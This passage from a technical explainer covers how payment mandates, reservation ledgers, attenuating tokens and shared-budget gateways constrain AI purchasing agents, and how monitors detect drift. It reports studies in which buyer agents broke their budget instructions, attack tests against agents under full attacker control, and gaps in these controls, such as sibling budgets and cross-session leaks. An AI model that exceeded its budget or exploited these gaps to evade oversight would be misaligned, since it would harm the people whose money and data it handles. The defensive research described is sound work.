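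Splitting the purchase into two mandates also helps the agent bargain. The price limit is in the Payment Mandate, which the merchant doesn't need to see, so supplier two can't raise its quote to match the limit. The agent reveals only the parts of the Checkout Mandate that apply to the current cart, so the supplier doesn't learn which competitors are on the list. A merchant that runs its own payment processor might see the price limit when the payment arrives, which is too late to affect this sale but could help the merchant negotiate the next one.

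### Who vouches for the buyer

These checks are only as reliable as the evidence that the buyer approved the constraints. AP2 allows two ways to provide this evidence. The buyer can sign mandates for any agent using a digital credential issued in advance by an outside party, such as a bank. Alternatively, the agent's provider can show her the mandate and sign it on her behalf. This is easier to set up, but the merchant then has to rely on the agent's own provider for evidence of her consent. The provider must also keep its signing key where the agent can't use it.

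Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, still a draft at version 0.1, differs most from AP2 on this point. According to *Legal Context Protocol*, a summary of several such schemes, an issuer first signs a credential that links the buyer's identity to a card or account and lasts about a year. The buyer then signs the limits for her agent. The evidence therefore starts with an issuer, and the agent's provider can't vouch for the buyer on its own.

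The two schemes can work together. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as a standard for expressing and communicating a buyer's consent, and Verifiable Intent as a standard for recording and verifying that consent as evidence. EMVCo, which maintains the card companies' shared technical specifications, has also published a framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments by 30 September, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*.

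### Reserving money before the agent spends it

A maximum price for each purchase doesn't limit the total if the agent makes several purchases. Suppose the manager has now activated the full $5,000, and the agent has split the sensor order between two suppliers. It has placed a $3,200 order with one, which the company hasn't paid for yet, and sent the other a binding offer of $1,500, which that supplier can turn into a contract by accepting.

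The bank balance still shows $5,000, but most of that money is spoken for. A reservation sets aside money for a commitment the company hasn't paid. Let L be the limit, P the amount paid and R the amount reserved. The amount the agent can still commit is

L − P − R = $5,000 − $0 − ($3,200 + $1,500) = $300.

The offer has to count against the limit even though the supplier may reject it. Otherwise the agent might treat the $1,800 as free and promise it to somebody else, and the supplier could then accept the original offer.

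The agent now needs a carrier for each shipment. It contacts two at the same time, offering one $250 and the other $200. Each request checks its own offer against the ledger, which shows $300 free, so both pass. Both offers go out before either request records a reservation, which is another time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. If both carriers accept, the company owes $5,150.

To prevent it, the ledger has to check and reserve in one atomic step, meaning that no other request can read or change the balance in between. For a new commitment of *x* dollars, the ledger tests whether

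P + R + *x* ≤ L,

and if so it adds *x* to R before handling another request. A database can do this with a lock or a single conditional update. The agent must wait for the reservation to succeed before it sends the offer. If the $250 request arrives first, the $200 request finds only $50 free and fails.

| Event | Paid | Reserved | Free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The manager activates the full limit | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
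| The agent places a $3,200 order | $0 | $3,200 | $1,800 |
| The agent sends a binding offer of $1,500 | $0 | $4,700 | $300 |
| The agent offers one carrier $250 | $0 | $4,950 | $50 |
| The agent tries to offer the other carrier $200, and the ledger refuses | $0 | $4,950 | $50 |
| The supplier accepts the $1,500 offer but charges only $1,350 | $1,350 | $3,450 | $200 |
| The agent offers the other carrier $200 | $1,350 | $3,650 | $0 |

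When a payment is made, the ledger moves that amount from "reserved" to "paid" and releases only the rest of the reservation, here $150. It can release a whole reservation when the seller rejects the offer, when the offer expires without acceptance, or when the seller confirms a cancellation. A timeout isn't enough, because the seller may have accepted in a reply that never arrived. Revoking the agent's authority doesn't release the money either, because the seller may still be able to accept the offer.

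AP2's signed receipts can help with this bookkeeping. Each receipt contains a hash of the closed mandate that the merchant or processor accepted or rejected, so the company can match the receipt to one reservation. An error receipt is much better evidence for releasing the reserved money than having no receipt at all.

But AP2's own budget constraint doesn't reserve money for offers. If *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>n</sub> are the amounts of earlier closed mandates under one Payment Mandate, a new payment of *x* passes when

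*x* + *c*<sub>1</sub> + … + *c*<sub>n</sub> ≤ L.

After approving the payment, the verifier adds *x* to the total. An offer the agent makes while bargaining isn't a closed mandate, so the formula doesn't count it. After the $3,200 order, a payment of $1,800 would pass even with the $1,500 offer outstanding. If the supplier then accepted the offer, the credential provider would refuse the $1,500 payment. The company would stay within its budget but break its promise to the supplier.

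AP2 also doesn't require the verifier to check the total and update it in one step. Instead, the agent's software is supposed to wait for a receipt rejecting one purchase before it signs an overlapping one under the same open mandate. Ordinary code, not the language model, should enforce this, for example by checking each mandate before the agent's key signs it. Credential providers and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. If an attacker controlled both the signing code and the model, protection against double spending would depend on whether these firms had chosen to check.

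The budget applies only to one Payment Mandate. If the manager signed a separate $5,000 mandate for each of two suppliers, the agent could spend $10,000 without exceeding either limit. A company that splits purchases this way would need its own ledger to track spending across the mandates, as it would for a Mission's limit on total spending.

Some products don't enforce the cumulative limits yet. Farigate, a vendor whose software checks AP2 mandates before a payment goes ahead, says in its documentation that it records the budget and recurrence constraints but does not yet enforce them across several payments. An auditor could discover overspending afterwards, but the software wouldn't prevent it.

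Dakota, a payments company, addresses a related problem in the early documentation for its own mandates. Each payee has a separate budget, so adding a supplier would raise the agent's total spending power even if no amount changed. Dakota therefore lets a customer add a payee only if the rule also has an overall limit on the amount or number of payments. Swapping one payee for another counts as adding, because the new payee starts with an unused budget. Removing a payee is always allowed. For the purchasing agent, approving supplier two would not by itself turn a $5,000 limit into a $10,000 one.

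### What happens when agents bargain

An accurate ledger prevents the agent from committing too much, but doesn't affect how well it negotiates. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied negotiation by having language models buy from and sell to one another.

The experiment used 100 real products, from electronics to cars and houses, with their retail prices. In each negotiation, the buyer and seller both knew the retail price. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer knew its budget. The seller tried to keep the price high, and the buyer tried to lower it. GPT-4o extracted the latest price from each exchange and determined whether the buyer had accepted. A negotiation with no deal after 30 rounds counted as a rejection.

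Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself. For 50 of the products, Zhu and colleagues tried five budgets: 120% of the retail price, the retail price, the midpoint between retail and wholesale, the wholesale price, and 80% of the wholesale price. If every pairing ran in full, there were 9 × 9 × 50 × 5 = 20,250 negotiations.

The main measure was the discount from the retail price. If *r* is the retail price and *p* the final price, the discount is

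(*r* − *p*) / *r*.

OpenAI's o3 obtained the largest discounts as a buyer and held its price exceptionally well as a seller, while GPT-3.5 was the weakest overall. When selling, GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, and DeepSeek-R1 earned 12 times as much. However, o3 closed fewer sales than average at every budget, while GPT-3.5 closed more than average but with thin profit margins.

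The choice of selling agent mattered more than the choice of buying agent. The best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while the gap between the best and worst sellers was 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. This comparison uses only one opponent, and a weak one, but it suggests that a company can't always make up for a strong seller by paying for a better buying agent.

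In a separate test with six sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, larger versions got better deals as both buyers and sellers, against one another and against DeepSeek-R1. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people with access to stronger models may get systematically better prices. To remove differences caused by failed deals, they also compared DeepSeek-R1 with weaker models on 39 negotiations that all the pairings had completed at every budget. Weak sellers still made much larger concessions to strong buyers.

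Some buyer agents broke their instructions by agreeing to prices above their budgets, and some seller agents did so by accepting less than the wholesale cost. Some buyers paid more than the retail price, even though both sides knew what it was. Other negotiations became repetitive and never reached a deal. Buyers with large budgets tended to settle too early, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. They obtained significantly larger discounts on the same products when their budgets were smaller.

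Part of that last difference may come from the design, since a buyer whose budget equals the wholesale cost needs a large discount to make any permitted deal. But this doesn't fully explain why buyers compromise more readily when their budget is well above the retail price. A generous limit may make a high price seem acceptable to the agent.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow a budget more reliably. The experiment was also simpler than most business purchases, because the agents negotiated only over price and the buyer had no second seller. A purchasing agent with a rival quote is in a stronger position. Better models wouldn't necessarily remove the gap between the two sides, though, because the seller can upgrade too.

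### A permitted price and a good price

In these negotiations, the budget was an instruction in the buyer's prompt, and no component outside the agent enforced it. AP2 would stop the clearest failure, overspending, if the budget were also the maximum in the Payment Mandate. The credential provider would then refuse any payment above it, even if the agent had misread its instructions.

A buyer with a budget of 120% of the retail price could still pay 115% and satisfy every constraint in its mandate. The mandate also allows the buyer to settle early or lose to a stronger negotiator. Because the mandates record the buyer's limits, they don't stop a merchant from accepting less than its costs. The merchant would need its own check before signing the checkout.

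A limit does put an upper bound on how much a poor negotiator can lose. Let *m* be the lowest total the supplier would have accepted, *p* the price the agent agreed and L the limit. If *m* ≤ *p* ≤ L, the avoidable loss is

*p* − *m* ≤ L − *m*.

Suppose supplier two would have sold the sensors for $4,400, including delivery, but the agent agrees to $4,990. Every check passes, and the company pays $590 more than it would have with better bargaining. The $5,000 limit caps this overpayment at $600.

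Lowering the limit to $4,500 would reduce the possible loss to $100. But the manager doesn't know *m*, the supplier's minimum. If it were $4,600, the lower limit would block a worthwhile purchase. She could instead keep the higher limit in the mandate, where the agent can't exceed it, and tell the agent to aim for $4,400. The agent might then settle early less often, but only if the higher number doesn't influence the model. Under AP2 the agent's software drafts the mandate, so the company would have to hide the limit from the part that negotiates.

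The formula also assumes that the sensors are worth buying. AP2's stated guarantee is that the worst-case effects are "strictly bounded" even if an attacker tricks the agent into a bad choice. This holds as long as the buyer has set the right constraints and the checks work. But the company could still lose the entire $5,000 if the agent buys sensors that don't fit its equipment. The merchant's signature proves what the merchant offered and at what price, but not that the product is any good.

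To judge a price, a checker needs something to compare it with. A rule could require the agent to obtain signed checkouts from two merchants and choose the cheaper. AP2 lets anyone define a new constraint by giving it a name, a data format and a method of evaluation, so a company could write this rule into a mandate. But a credential provider that didn't recognise the constraint would have to refuse the payment or go back to the manager for approval. The agent might also collect a second quote from an expensive supplier to make the first look good.

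A bad but permitted deal may be hard to undo. AP2 keeps the mandates and receipts so a card network can settle disputes by comparing what the buyer approved with what the agent bought. If the manager signed a $5,000 limit, these records would show that a $4,990 payment was within her instructions. They would help her if a merchant charged more than the agreed price, but probably not if her agent negotiated badly.

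The agent still has to arrange delivery. It could buy this from a carrier as an ordinary service, but it originally planned to hire another company's shipping agent and let that agent spend some of the money. Under AP2, one shopping agent could in principle delegate a mandate to another, but the current specification does not cover the rules for doing so.

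## Passing limited authority to other agents: attenuating tokens and shared budgets

To let another company's agent book a lorry, the purchasing agent could ask the manager's authorization server for a second credential. OAuth has a standard exchange for this, but every hand-over needs a working connection to the server. The alternative is attenuation, in which the purchasing agent adds restrictions to a credential it already holds and passes on the restricted version. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known way to do this, though it predates language-model agents.

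### How a holder narrows a macaroon

A macaroon is a token that carries a signature and a list of conditions called caveats. The service that issued it accepts a request only if every caveat holds. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short digest. Nobody can produce the right digest without the key, or work out the key from the digest.

Suppose the company's payment service issues a macaroon to the purchasing agent. The service has a secret key K, picks a random identifier *n*, and adds the caveat *c*<sub>1</sub>, "amount ≤ $5,000". It then calculates

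s<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(K, *n*),
s<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(s<sub>0</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub>).

The agent receives *n*, *c*<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>1</sub>, but not s<sub>0</sub>. To narrow the macaroon, it writes a new caveat *c*<sub>2</sub>, "amount ≤ $600", and uses the signature it holds as the key for the next one:

s<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(s<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>).

It sends *n*, *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> to the shipping agent and keeps *s*<sub>1</sub>. The payment service takes no part in this and gets no indication that it has happened.

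The shipping agent can add a third caveat in the same way, but it can't remove the second, because a token without *c*<sub>2</sub> would need the signature s<sub>1</sub>, which the agent never received and can't work out from s<sub>2</sub>. Changing the second caveat to allow $6,000 fails for the same reason. Adding a new caveat that allows $6,000 doesn't raise the limit, because the $600 caveat still has to hold. To check a request, the payment service recalculates the whole chain from K and compares the result with the signature in the token. López-Alt (2013) formally defined security for such schemes and gave several constructions in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*.

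This method is fast, but only a service that knows K can check the signature. If several services accept the same macaroon, each needs K and could then issue its own macaroons. The IETF Internet-Draft *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) gives this as a reason to look for an alternative.

### The shipping agent's token

The sensors cost $4,400, which leaves $600 for delivery. The purchasing agent wants the shipping agent to pay one of two carriers, by Friday evening, and only after the company has paid supplier two. Its token could carry these caveats:

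| Condition | Caveat in the token | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | payee is carrier A or carrier B | The payment service compares it with the payee in the request |
| Amount | amount ≤ $600 | The payment service compares it with the amount in the request |
| Expiry | time ≤ Friday, 18:00 | The payment service reads its own clock |
| Prior payment | proof from the accounts system that the company has paid supplier two | The accounts system checks its records and issues the proof, and the payment service verifies the proof |

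The last condition is a third-party caveat, which Birgisson and colleagues regard as their main innovation. The payment service may not have the records to match invoices to deliveries, so the token names a system that does. The shipping agent must get a proof from that system, the accounts system, and attach it to its payment request before the token can be used. The token can also require a recent proof, so that one obtained on Monday can't be used on Friday if supplier two has refunded the money in between.

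Neither agent enforces any of these conditions. This matters most for the shipping agent, because it belongs to another company and the manager cannot inspect it.

Like a Mission's max_amount, the amount caveat applies to each request separately, so the shipping agent could pay carrier A $600 ten times.

### Tokens built for chains of agents

A macaroon is also a bearer token unless a caveat requires proof of who holds it. Without that caveat, anyone who finds a token leaked by the shipping agent can use it to pay the carriers. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) also lets holders narrow their tokens, but it uses public-key signatures instead of a shared key. It is an individual Internet-Draft, dated 15 June 2026 and due to expire on 17 December. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, and no IETF working group has adopted the draft.

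Each of these tokens lists the tools its holder may call, with constraints on their arguments, and contains the holder's public key. A root issuer, such as the company's authorization server, signs the first token in a chain. To delegate, the purchasing agent writes a new token for the shipping agent's key, links it to its own token and signs it. The shipping agent presents the chain with each call, along with a signature made with its own private key. The enforcement point then needs only the root issuer's public key to check the following:

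1. Every token in the chain has a valid signature from the holder of the one before it.
2. No token grants more than its parent, lasts longer than its parent or exceeds the permitted number of delegations.
3. The caller has the private key that belongs to the last token.
4. The call satisfies the last token's constraints.

Macaroons have no equivalent of the second check, because a caveat can only reduce authority. Here each token restates the authority it grants, so the enforcement point must compare the two lists, as an authorization server does under the subset rule for Missions. Niyikiza restricts the kinds of constraint so that software can make this comparison.

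The shipping agent sees the purchasing agent's broader token because that token is part of the chain, but can't use it without the purchasing agent's private key. The shipping agent could still try to persuade the purchasing agent to use the token, and signatures don't prevent that.

The recipient, amount and expiry conditions carry over easily. The prior-payment condition is harder, because Niyikiza's constraints apply to a call's arguments, which don't include whether the company has paid supplier two. The payment service would have to check that separately, or someone would have to extend the constraints to cover it.

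The calculations take very little time. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, measured a median of 0.015 milliseconds on a laptop processor for a comparable step, in which a gateway narrows an agent's authority and signs the result. This excludes network traffic, which holder-side narrowing avoids.

Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that combines macaroons with an automatic choice of scope based on the meaning of the task. They point out that a model may choose the scope, while the cryptography only stops later holders from expanding it. If the purchasing agent misreads the manager's instructions and authorizes delivery to the wrong warehouse, the chain will still treat that authorization as valid.

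### Two valid tokens that add up to $6,000

Suppose the purchasing agent instead splits the sensor order between two sub-agents and gives each a token capped at $3,000. Both caps are below $5,000, so each token is a valid narrowing and every check in the chain succeeds. The sub-agents each spend $3,000, so the company spends $6,000 in total.

One sub-agent is enough to cause the same problem, because giving the shipping agent a $600 token leaves the purchasing agent's own $5,000 limit unchanged. Attenuation copies authority and restricts the copy. This works for permission to read a catalogue, which any number of agents can use at once, but when one agent spends money, less must remain for the others.

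Let B be the parent's remaining budget and *b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b*<sub>n</sub> the budgets of its sub-agents. Attenuation checks that *b*<sub>i</sub> ≤ B for each sub-agent. To prevent overspending, the system has to check that

*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>n</sub> ≤ B,

where *b*<sub>0</sub> is what the parent keeps. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) makes the same argument about agents that open several sub-tasks at once, and requires an atomic reservation for each one. An offline token can't perform this check, since somebody reading one sub-agent's token can't tell how many others exist.

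*AIP* (2026), a protocol for identity and delegation between agents, puts a budget in each token. This budget is a ceiling for that token, and the verifier doesn't keep a running total of spending. Agents record their actual costs when they finish, which helps an auditor, but AIP relies on the software that runs the agents to enforce the total.

Similar overspending already happens. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier catalogue of 63 budget overruns in production systems.

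### Fixed shares or a shared counter

The company can keep the total at $5,000 either by dividing the money in advance or by making both sub-agents draw on one account.

| | Fixed shares | Shared counter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the sub-agents hold | $3,000 for one and $2,000 for the other | The right to reserve money from a common $5,000 |
| If a sub-agent loses its connection | It can go on spending its own share | It has to stop |
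| If one supplier costs more than expected | The sub-agent needs a transfer | It reserves more, if any is left |
| Main drawback | Money sits idle in one share while the other runs out | Every commitment waits for the counter |

For example, one supplier might charge $2,600 and the other $2,300. The $4,900 total is within budget, but under fixed shares the sub-agent with $2,000 can't place its $2,300 order, even though the other has $400 to spare. With a shared counter, both orders would go through.

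Zhu and Wang argue that no protocol can combine the flexibility of the counter with the independence of fixed shares. Suppose $100 is left in the common account when both sub-agents lose contact with it and with each other. Neither can tell whether the other has spent the $100. Any rule that lets one of them spend it must let the other spend it too, and then they may spend $200. An agent can therefore spend safely while disconnected only if the money has already been set aside for it alone.

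Their own design uses fixed shares that agents can transfer when they are connected. Each share is a credit with one owner. Delegating part of it removes that part from the parent and creates a new credit for the child in the same step, so the transfer moves money where a token would have copied it. Their ledger keeps the sum

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + forfeited

equal to the amount the user first issued. "Quarantined" money belongs to a payment that an agent has sent without learning whether it went through.

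Dividing the money correctly doesn't prevent overspending if the system mishandles a timeout. For example, a parent agent might give two sub-agents $2,500 each. The second spends its share. The first sends a payment of $2,500 and gets no reply, so the software in charge treats that sub-agent as crashed and returns its $2,500 to the parent. The parent passes the money to the second sub-agent, which spends it. Then the original payment goes through. The company has now paid $7,500, although the parent never handed out more than $5,000 at a time. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the first sub-agent's $2,500 would have stayed in quarantine until the payment service proved that no payment had happened, or forever if it never could.

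Shared sub-agents cause another error. If both branches hire the same shipping agent and each gives it a reference to the same $600 delivery budget, adding up the references gives the agent $1,200. The ledger has to count both references as one credit.

Zhu and Wang prove that their rules preserve the budget, assuming that every payment passes through a trusted gateway. They also exhaustively checked limited versions of the protocol and crashed two cooperating processes to see whether the ledger recovered. The budget held in every schedule they evaluated. These tests used no language models or real payment providers, so they support the bookkeeping more than any claim about how agents behave in practice.

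### Bounded Agents: one history for the whole chain

Individually permitted steps can also add up to a leak when different agents take them. For example, the purchasing agent might read confidential stock records, and the shipping agent might then email an outside carrier. Muruaga's system deals with this by sending every tool call from every agent in a session through one gateway that keeps a record of what the other agents have done.

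A scope in this system has four parts, which are the permitted resources R, action types A, data classifications D and a set X of forbidden combinations of actions. When an agent delegates, the gateway combines the agent's scope with the scope for the sub-agent's role:

S<sub>1</sub> ⊓ S<sub>2</sub> = (R<sub>1</sub> ∩ R<sub>2</sub>, A<sub>1</sub> ∩ A<sub>2</sub>, D<sub>1</sub> ∩ D<sub>2</sub>, X<sub>1</sub> ∪ X<sub>2</sub>).

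An agent that passes authority to another can remove permissions or add prohibitions, but not the reverse. For example, a prohibition might forbid sending anything outside the company after any agent in the chain has read confidential data. If the purchasing agent has read such data, the gateway blocks the shipping agent's email to an outside address.

Muruaga also attaches budgets to the chain. They limit things like the number of delegations, irreversible actions and computing cost, and one limits "blast radius", a score from 0 to 1 for how much harm access to a resource could do. None of them tracks the money spent on purchases. Each sub-agent starts with its parent's past consumption counted against it, so if the purchasing agent has 0.5 of its blast-radius budget left, the shipping agent has at most 0.5. Muruaga uses this rule to prove that the harm an agent could do never grows along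 a chain of delegations.

The theorem compares an agent with its parent and doesn't cover siblings. Two sub-agents of the same parent could each inherit 0.5 and use 0.4, which satisfies the theorem even though their total of 0.8 exceeds what the parent had. A gateway with a single counter for the session would stop the second sub-agent, but the theorem doesn't require such a counter. Muruaga ran 99 delegation scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all gave the expected result. The categories he lists don't include two sub-agents competing for one budget.

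The tests against attacks are more extensive. In one, Muruaga assumed that an attacker had complete control of the model, and inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The test used 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, the simulated office and banking tasks also used to test Progent. With the gateway, no attempts to send data out succeeded, compared with 75% to 100% without protection. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attempts to destroy data, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attempts to manipulate records.

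These figures depend heavily on the list of forbidden combinations. On InjecAgent, another set of attacks, a complete list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing a single pair let 39.9% through. Such a list mostly can't stop an attack that needs only one permitted action, and 60.4% of InjecAgent's direct attacks still succeeded.

The gateway also made agents less likely to complete the user's task. Across 949 task-and-attack combinations, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when Muruaga simulated a person approving the high-impact actions. This can happen in sensor purchasing, where the task may require both reading stock records and writing to a carrier. The manager can exempt that pair of actions before the session begins, but doing so allows the leak the rule was meant to prevent.

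Muruaga is an independent researcher who designed some of the attacks himself, and all the tasks are synthetic. He also notes that the history covers only one session, so an agent can read the records in one session and send them in the next. This gap would affect long purchases.

### AID-Guard: one reservation, at most one effect

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) addresses the problem of lost replies. A user approves a list of effects, and a central store tracks how many times the agents may use each approval. Sub-agents draw on the same store, so they share a count of effects rather than dollars.

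If the shipping agent proposes to pay carrier A $500, the system handles the request as follows:

1. It checks the request against the approved list. At this stage the agent has gained no authority.
2. In one transaction, it reserves one use and issues a capability, a credential that works once and only for this request.
3. The component that holds the company's payment credentials claims the capability. Just before sending the payment, it checks again that the request is unchanged and that the provider's records still match what the user approved.
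4. If the reply gets lost, the reservation stays charged. The system asks the provider what happened and doesn't send a second payment in the meantime.
5. It frees the reservation only if the provider confirms that no payment took place and will reject the original request should it still arrive. The system may then either release the reservation or transfer it to exactly one replacement.

The result is that each reservation *r* leads to at most one effect, or

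|E(*r*)| ≤ 1,

where E(*r*) includes the effects of any replacement. The guarantee depends on the provider. It has to recognise repeated requests, answer questions about their final state and permanently cancel one that hasn't arrived yet. With a provider that can't do this, an unclear payment simply stays charged until somebody sorts it out.

Tong and colleagues tried this in the test mode of Stripe, a payments company. All 210 trials ended as they had predicted. They also sent a confirmation and a cancellation for the same payment simultaneously 30 times. No duplicate payment resulted, but the cancellation got there first every time, so these trials provide little evidence about what happens when the confirmation does. Ten further trials, in which the system crashed after the provider had cancelled a payment, also produced no duplicates.

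The researchers tested AID-Guard by submitting 44 attack sequences directly, as if an attacker fully controlled the agent. Without protection, all 44 caused harm. AID-Guard blocked every attack and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests.

AID-Guard disrupted ordinary work far more than Muruaga's gateway did, although the two experiments used different models and settings. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 harmless tasks with AID-Guard and 41 without it. Qwen3 Max completed 25 with it and 42 without it. Most of the additional failures came from calls to an approved function with arguments that differed from those on the list. An agent that is still looking for a carrier would run into this problem constantly, because nobody can approve an exact payment to a company the agent hasn't found.

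Tong and colleagues then tried a looser approval, which fixed the type of action and allowed three uses. In a fresh set of runs, completed tasks rose from 12 to 22 for DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 for Qwen, and none of the 864 attack episodes caused harm. The exact gain is uncertain because the models' answers vary from run to run, but it suggests that much of the drop in completed tasks comes from how narrowly the user has to write the approval.

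The prototype is also slow, with a protected request taking a median of 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds without protection. Separate measurements show how much a shared counter slows down when several agents use it at once. 99% of operations finished within 0.7 milliseconds when one process was writing to the database, and within about 105 milliseconds when eight were. This delay wouldn't matter for a purchasing agent that places a few orders a day, but it might for thousands of agents paying for individual web requests.

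### When may a sub-agent delegate again?

The shipping agent may hand the last few miles of a delivery to a local haulier's agent. Niyikiza's tokens, AIP and Muruaga's gateway all limit the number of delegations in a chain. A limit of three prevents endless chains, but it applies equally to a timetable search and a non-refundable booking.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose criteria that depend on the task, drawing largely on research into human organisations. These include how easily the delegator can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. If software can check the outcome, an agent may safely use a helper it knows nothing about. Work that is hard to check calls for a trusted helper or costly supervision, and irreversible steps such as a financial trade need stricter limits on authority and liability.

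In the delivery example, this would let the shipping agent pass on requests for quotes freely, as well as bookings that the company can cancel without a fee. For a non-refundable booking, it would have to go back to the purchasing agent, and perhaps to the manager. The purchasing agent could write this rule into the token, as long as the payment service can tell which bookings are refundable.

Tomašev and colleagues also worry that agents in long delegation chains will exercise too little judgement. If agent A instructs B and B instructs C, each may carry out any request that doesn't break an obvious rule, so a small misunderstanding at the top reaches the bottom unchallenged. They want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and to question the delegator or ask for a person. This makes the agents responsible for part of the check. The evidence from Claude Code's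 auto mode suggests caution, since its classifier did worst when the user's intent was unclear. It is useful for an agent to stop when it has doubts, but its requests should still go through the enforcement point even when it is confident.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes that a central authorization engine check delegated authority, because the contents of a token are fixed once it is issued. Each delegation is a kind of contract with conditions, such as "valid only on secure hardware". The engine stores these contracts as links in a graph that connects users, agents and resources. When an agent makes a request, the engine looks for a path from the agent back to a user and checks the conditions on each link at that moment. It ignores any link whose conditions fail. The scope must also narrow along the path from user to agent, and the company's existing access rules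 still apply.

In the delivery example, the purchasing agent's contract with the shipping agent might be valid only while the sensor order is open. If the shipping agent hires the haulier, the haulier's request depends on both contracts. Once the order closes, the engine refuses the haulier's requests as well, without having to find and change the haulier's tokens.

This approach handles changing conditions much better than an offline chain does, though it needs the engine for every request. That is reasonable within one company, but the shipping agent and the haulier belong to two other companies, and someone would have to persuade both to register their agents and delegations with the manager's engine. In such cases, a signed chain with a few third-party conditions may be more practical, with all the parties' claims brought together only at the payment service.

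### Does a narrower token make the recipient any safer?

All these schemes restrict the shipping agent without making it any better at shipping. It might still book a lorry for the wrong day, choose an unreliable carrier from the two approved, or follow a malicious instruction that stays within $600. Muruaga accepts this limitation in his own system, which doesn't try to determine whether a permitted action is the right one.

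The token's limit caps the loss from the $600 delivery budget, but the lorry will also be carrying $4,400 of sensors. An incompetent shipping agent can lose the whole consignment without exceeding its token's spending limit. The company has delegated control over the sensors along with the money, and no caveat mentions them. A purchasing agent that looked only at the $600 would underestimate how much it was entrusting to the shipping agent.

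Conditions on the outcome answer the objection better. The token could require proof from the company's warehouse that the sensors have arrived before the carrier receives any money. The shipping agent then gains nothing for the carrier by making false claims, and the manager doesn't have to judge the agent's competence in advance. But a carrier may refuse to work without a deposit. The warehouse can also confirm that 200 sensors arrived more easily than it can confirm that they still work, and checking on arrival is too late to prevent a consignment from being lost on the way.

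The company has to estimate how far it can trust the shipping agent on anything it can't verify. Tomašev and colleagues say this trust should match what the agent can actually do, which they call trust calibration. They warn that models tend to be overconfident, so an agent's account of its own abilities is weak evidence. They also compare the cost of hiring an unknown agent with the cost of using a known one or doing the job directly. For a $600 delivery, the purchasing agent might do better to book the carrier itself.

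Attenuation still lets a company try an unfamiliar agent on one small, reversible job without exposing the rest of its budget. But a good result is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave once the shipping company changes the agent's model or instructions, and the new version can still sign with the same key.

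## Detecting that an agent's behaviour has drifted

If the shipping company replaces its agent's model, every signature is still valid, and the purchasing company may first notice the change from the agent's behaviour. Monitors are programs that watch for such changes and raise an alarm. Their designers use "drift" for at least four different measurements, only one of which is whether the agent has left its authorized task. A purchasing agent that switches to a cheaper supplier could trigger an alarm based on any of these measurements without doing anything wrong.

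### Four measurements that go by the same name

| Signal | What the monitor measures | Baseline | How a legitimate change of plan could set it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking an explicit limit | Whether an action, or a listed combination of actions, violates a rule | The written grant | Supplier two isn't on the list of payees, so the agent's first attempt to order from it is a violation |
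| Departing from the approved task | Whether the steps so far still serve the task | The task description the approver accepted | The agent spends ten steps comparing carriers, which the manager's request never mentioned |
| Departing from the agent's past pattern | How often, or in what order, the agent calls its tools | Records of earlier behaviour | The agent has always bought from one supplier and now negotiates with a second |
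| A change in components | Whether the model, instructions and tools are the same | A fingerprint or test result from the time of approval | The agent installs a tool for freight quotes because supplier two doesn't deliver |

Enforcement points already check explicit limits, but the absence of recorded violations is weak evidence that an agent is behaving as approved. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) proves that no calculation on the violation record alone can determine whether an agent has drifted. The proof compares a normal history with a drifted one, neither of which contains a forbidden action. Both produce the same empty record, so no calculation on it can distinguish them. Better scoring of violations therefore won't help unless the monitor also keeps a description of the approved behaviour.

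An agent's behaviour can also match its past pattern but not its approved task, or the reverse. If an agent has added needless checks to every order for months, those checks look normal against its history, although nobody asked for them. An agent that tries a second supplier for the first time departs from its history but may be doing exactly what the manager wants.

A company can easily detect changes to components it can inspect. *Agentic JWT* (2025) uses checksums to detect software impersonating an agent, and adds less than 2 milliseconds. In the Delegation Receipt Protocol, an individual draft on the IETF site, the user signs a hash of the operator's instructions and a commitment to the model's state before the agent acts, so that a later check can compare against them. But a checksum or hash can't show whether a change matters. *MCPShield* (2026) has a language model compare a tool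 server's recent behaviour with an earlier period and score the difference from 1 to 5. It also tells the model that new domains and changes in the number of tools can be harmless.

A company that rents its model cannot fingerprint the model file, so it has to test the model's behaviour repeatedly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one such test and its results on models deliberately altered by known amounts. A single overall score would have missed the change, because only some of the measured qualities were affected. The result also depended on how much the model reasoned before answering.

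### Comparing each step with the approved task

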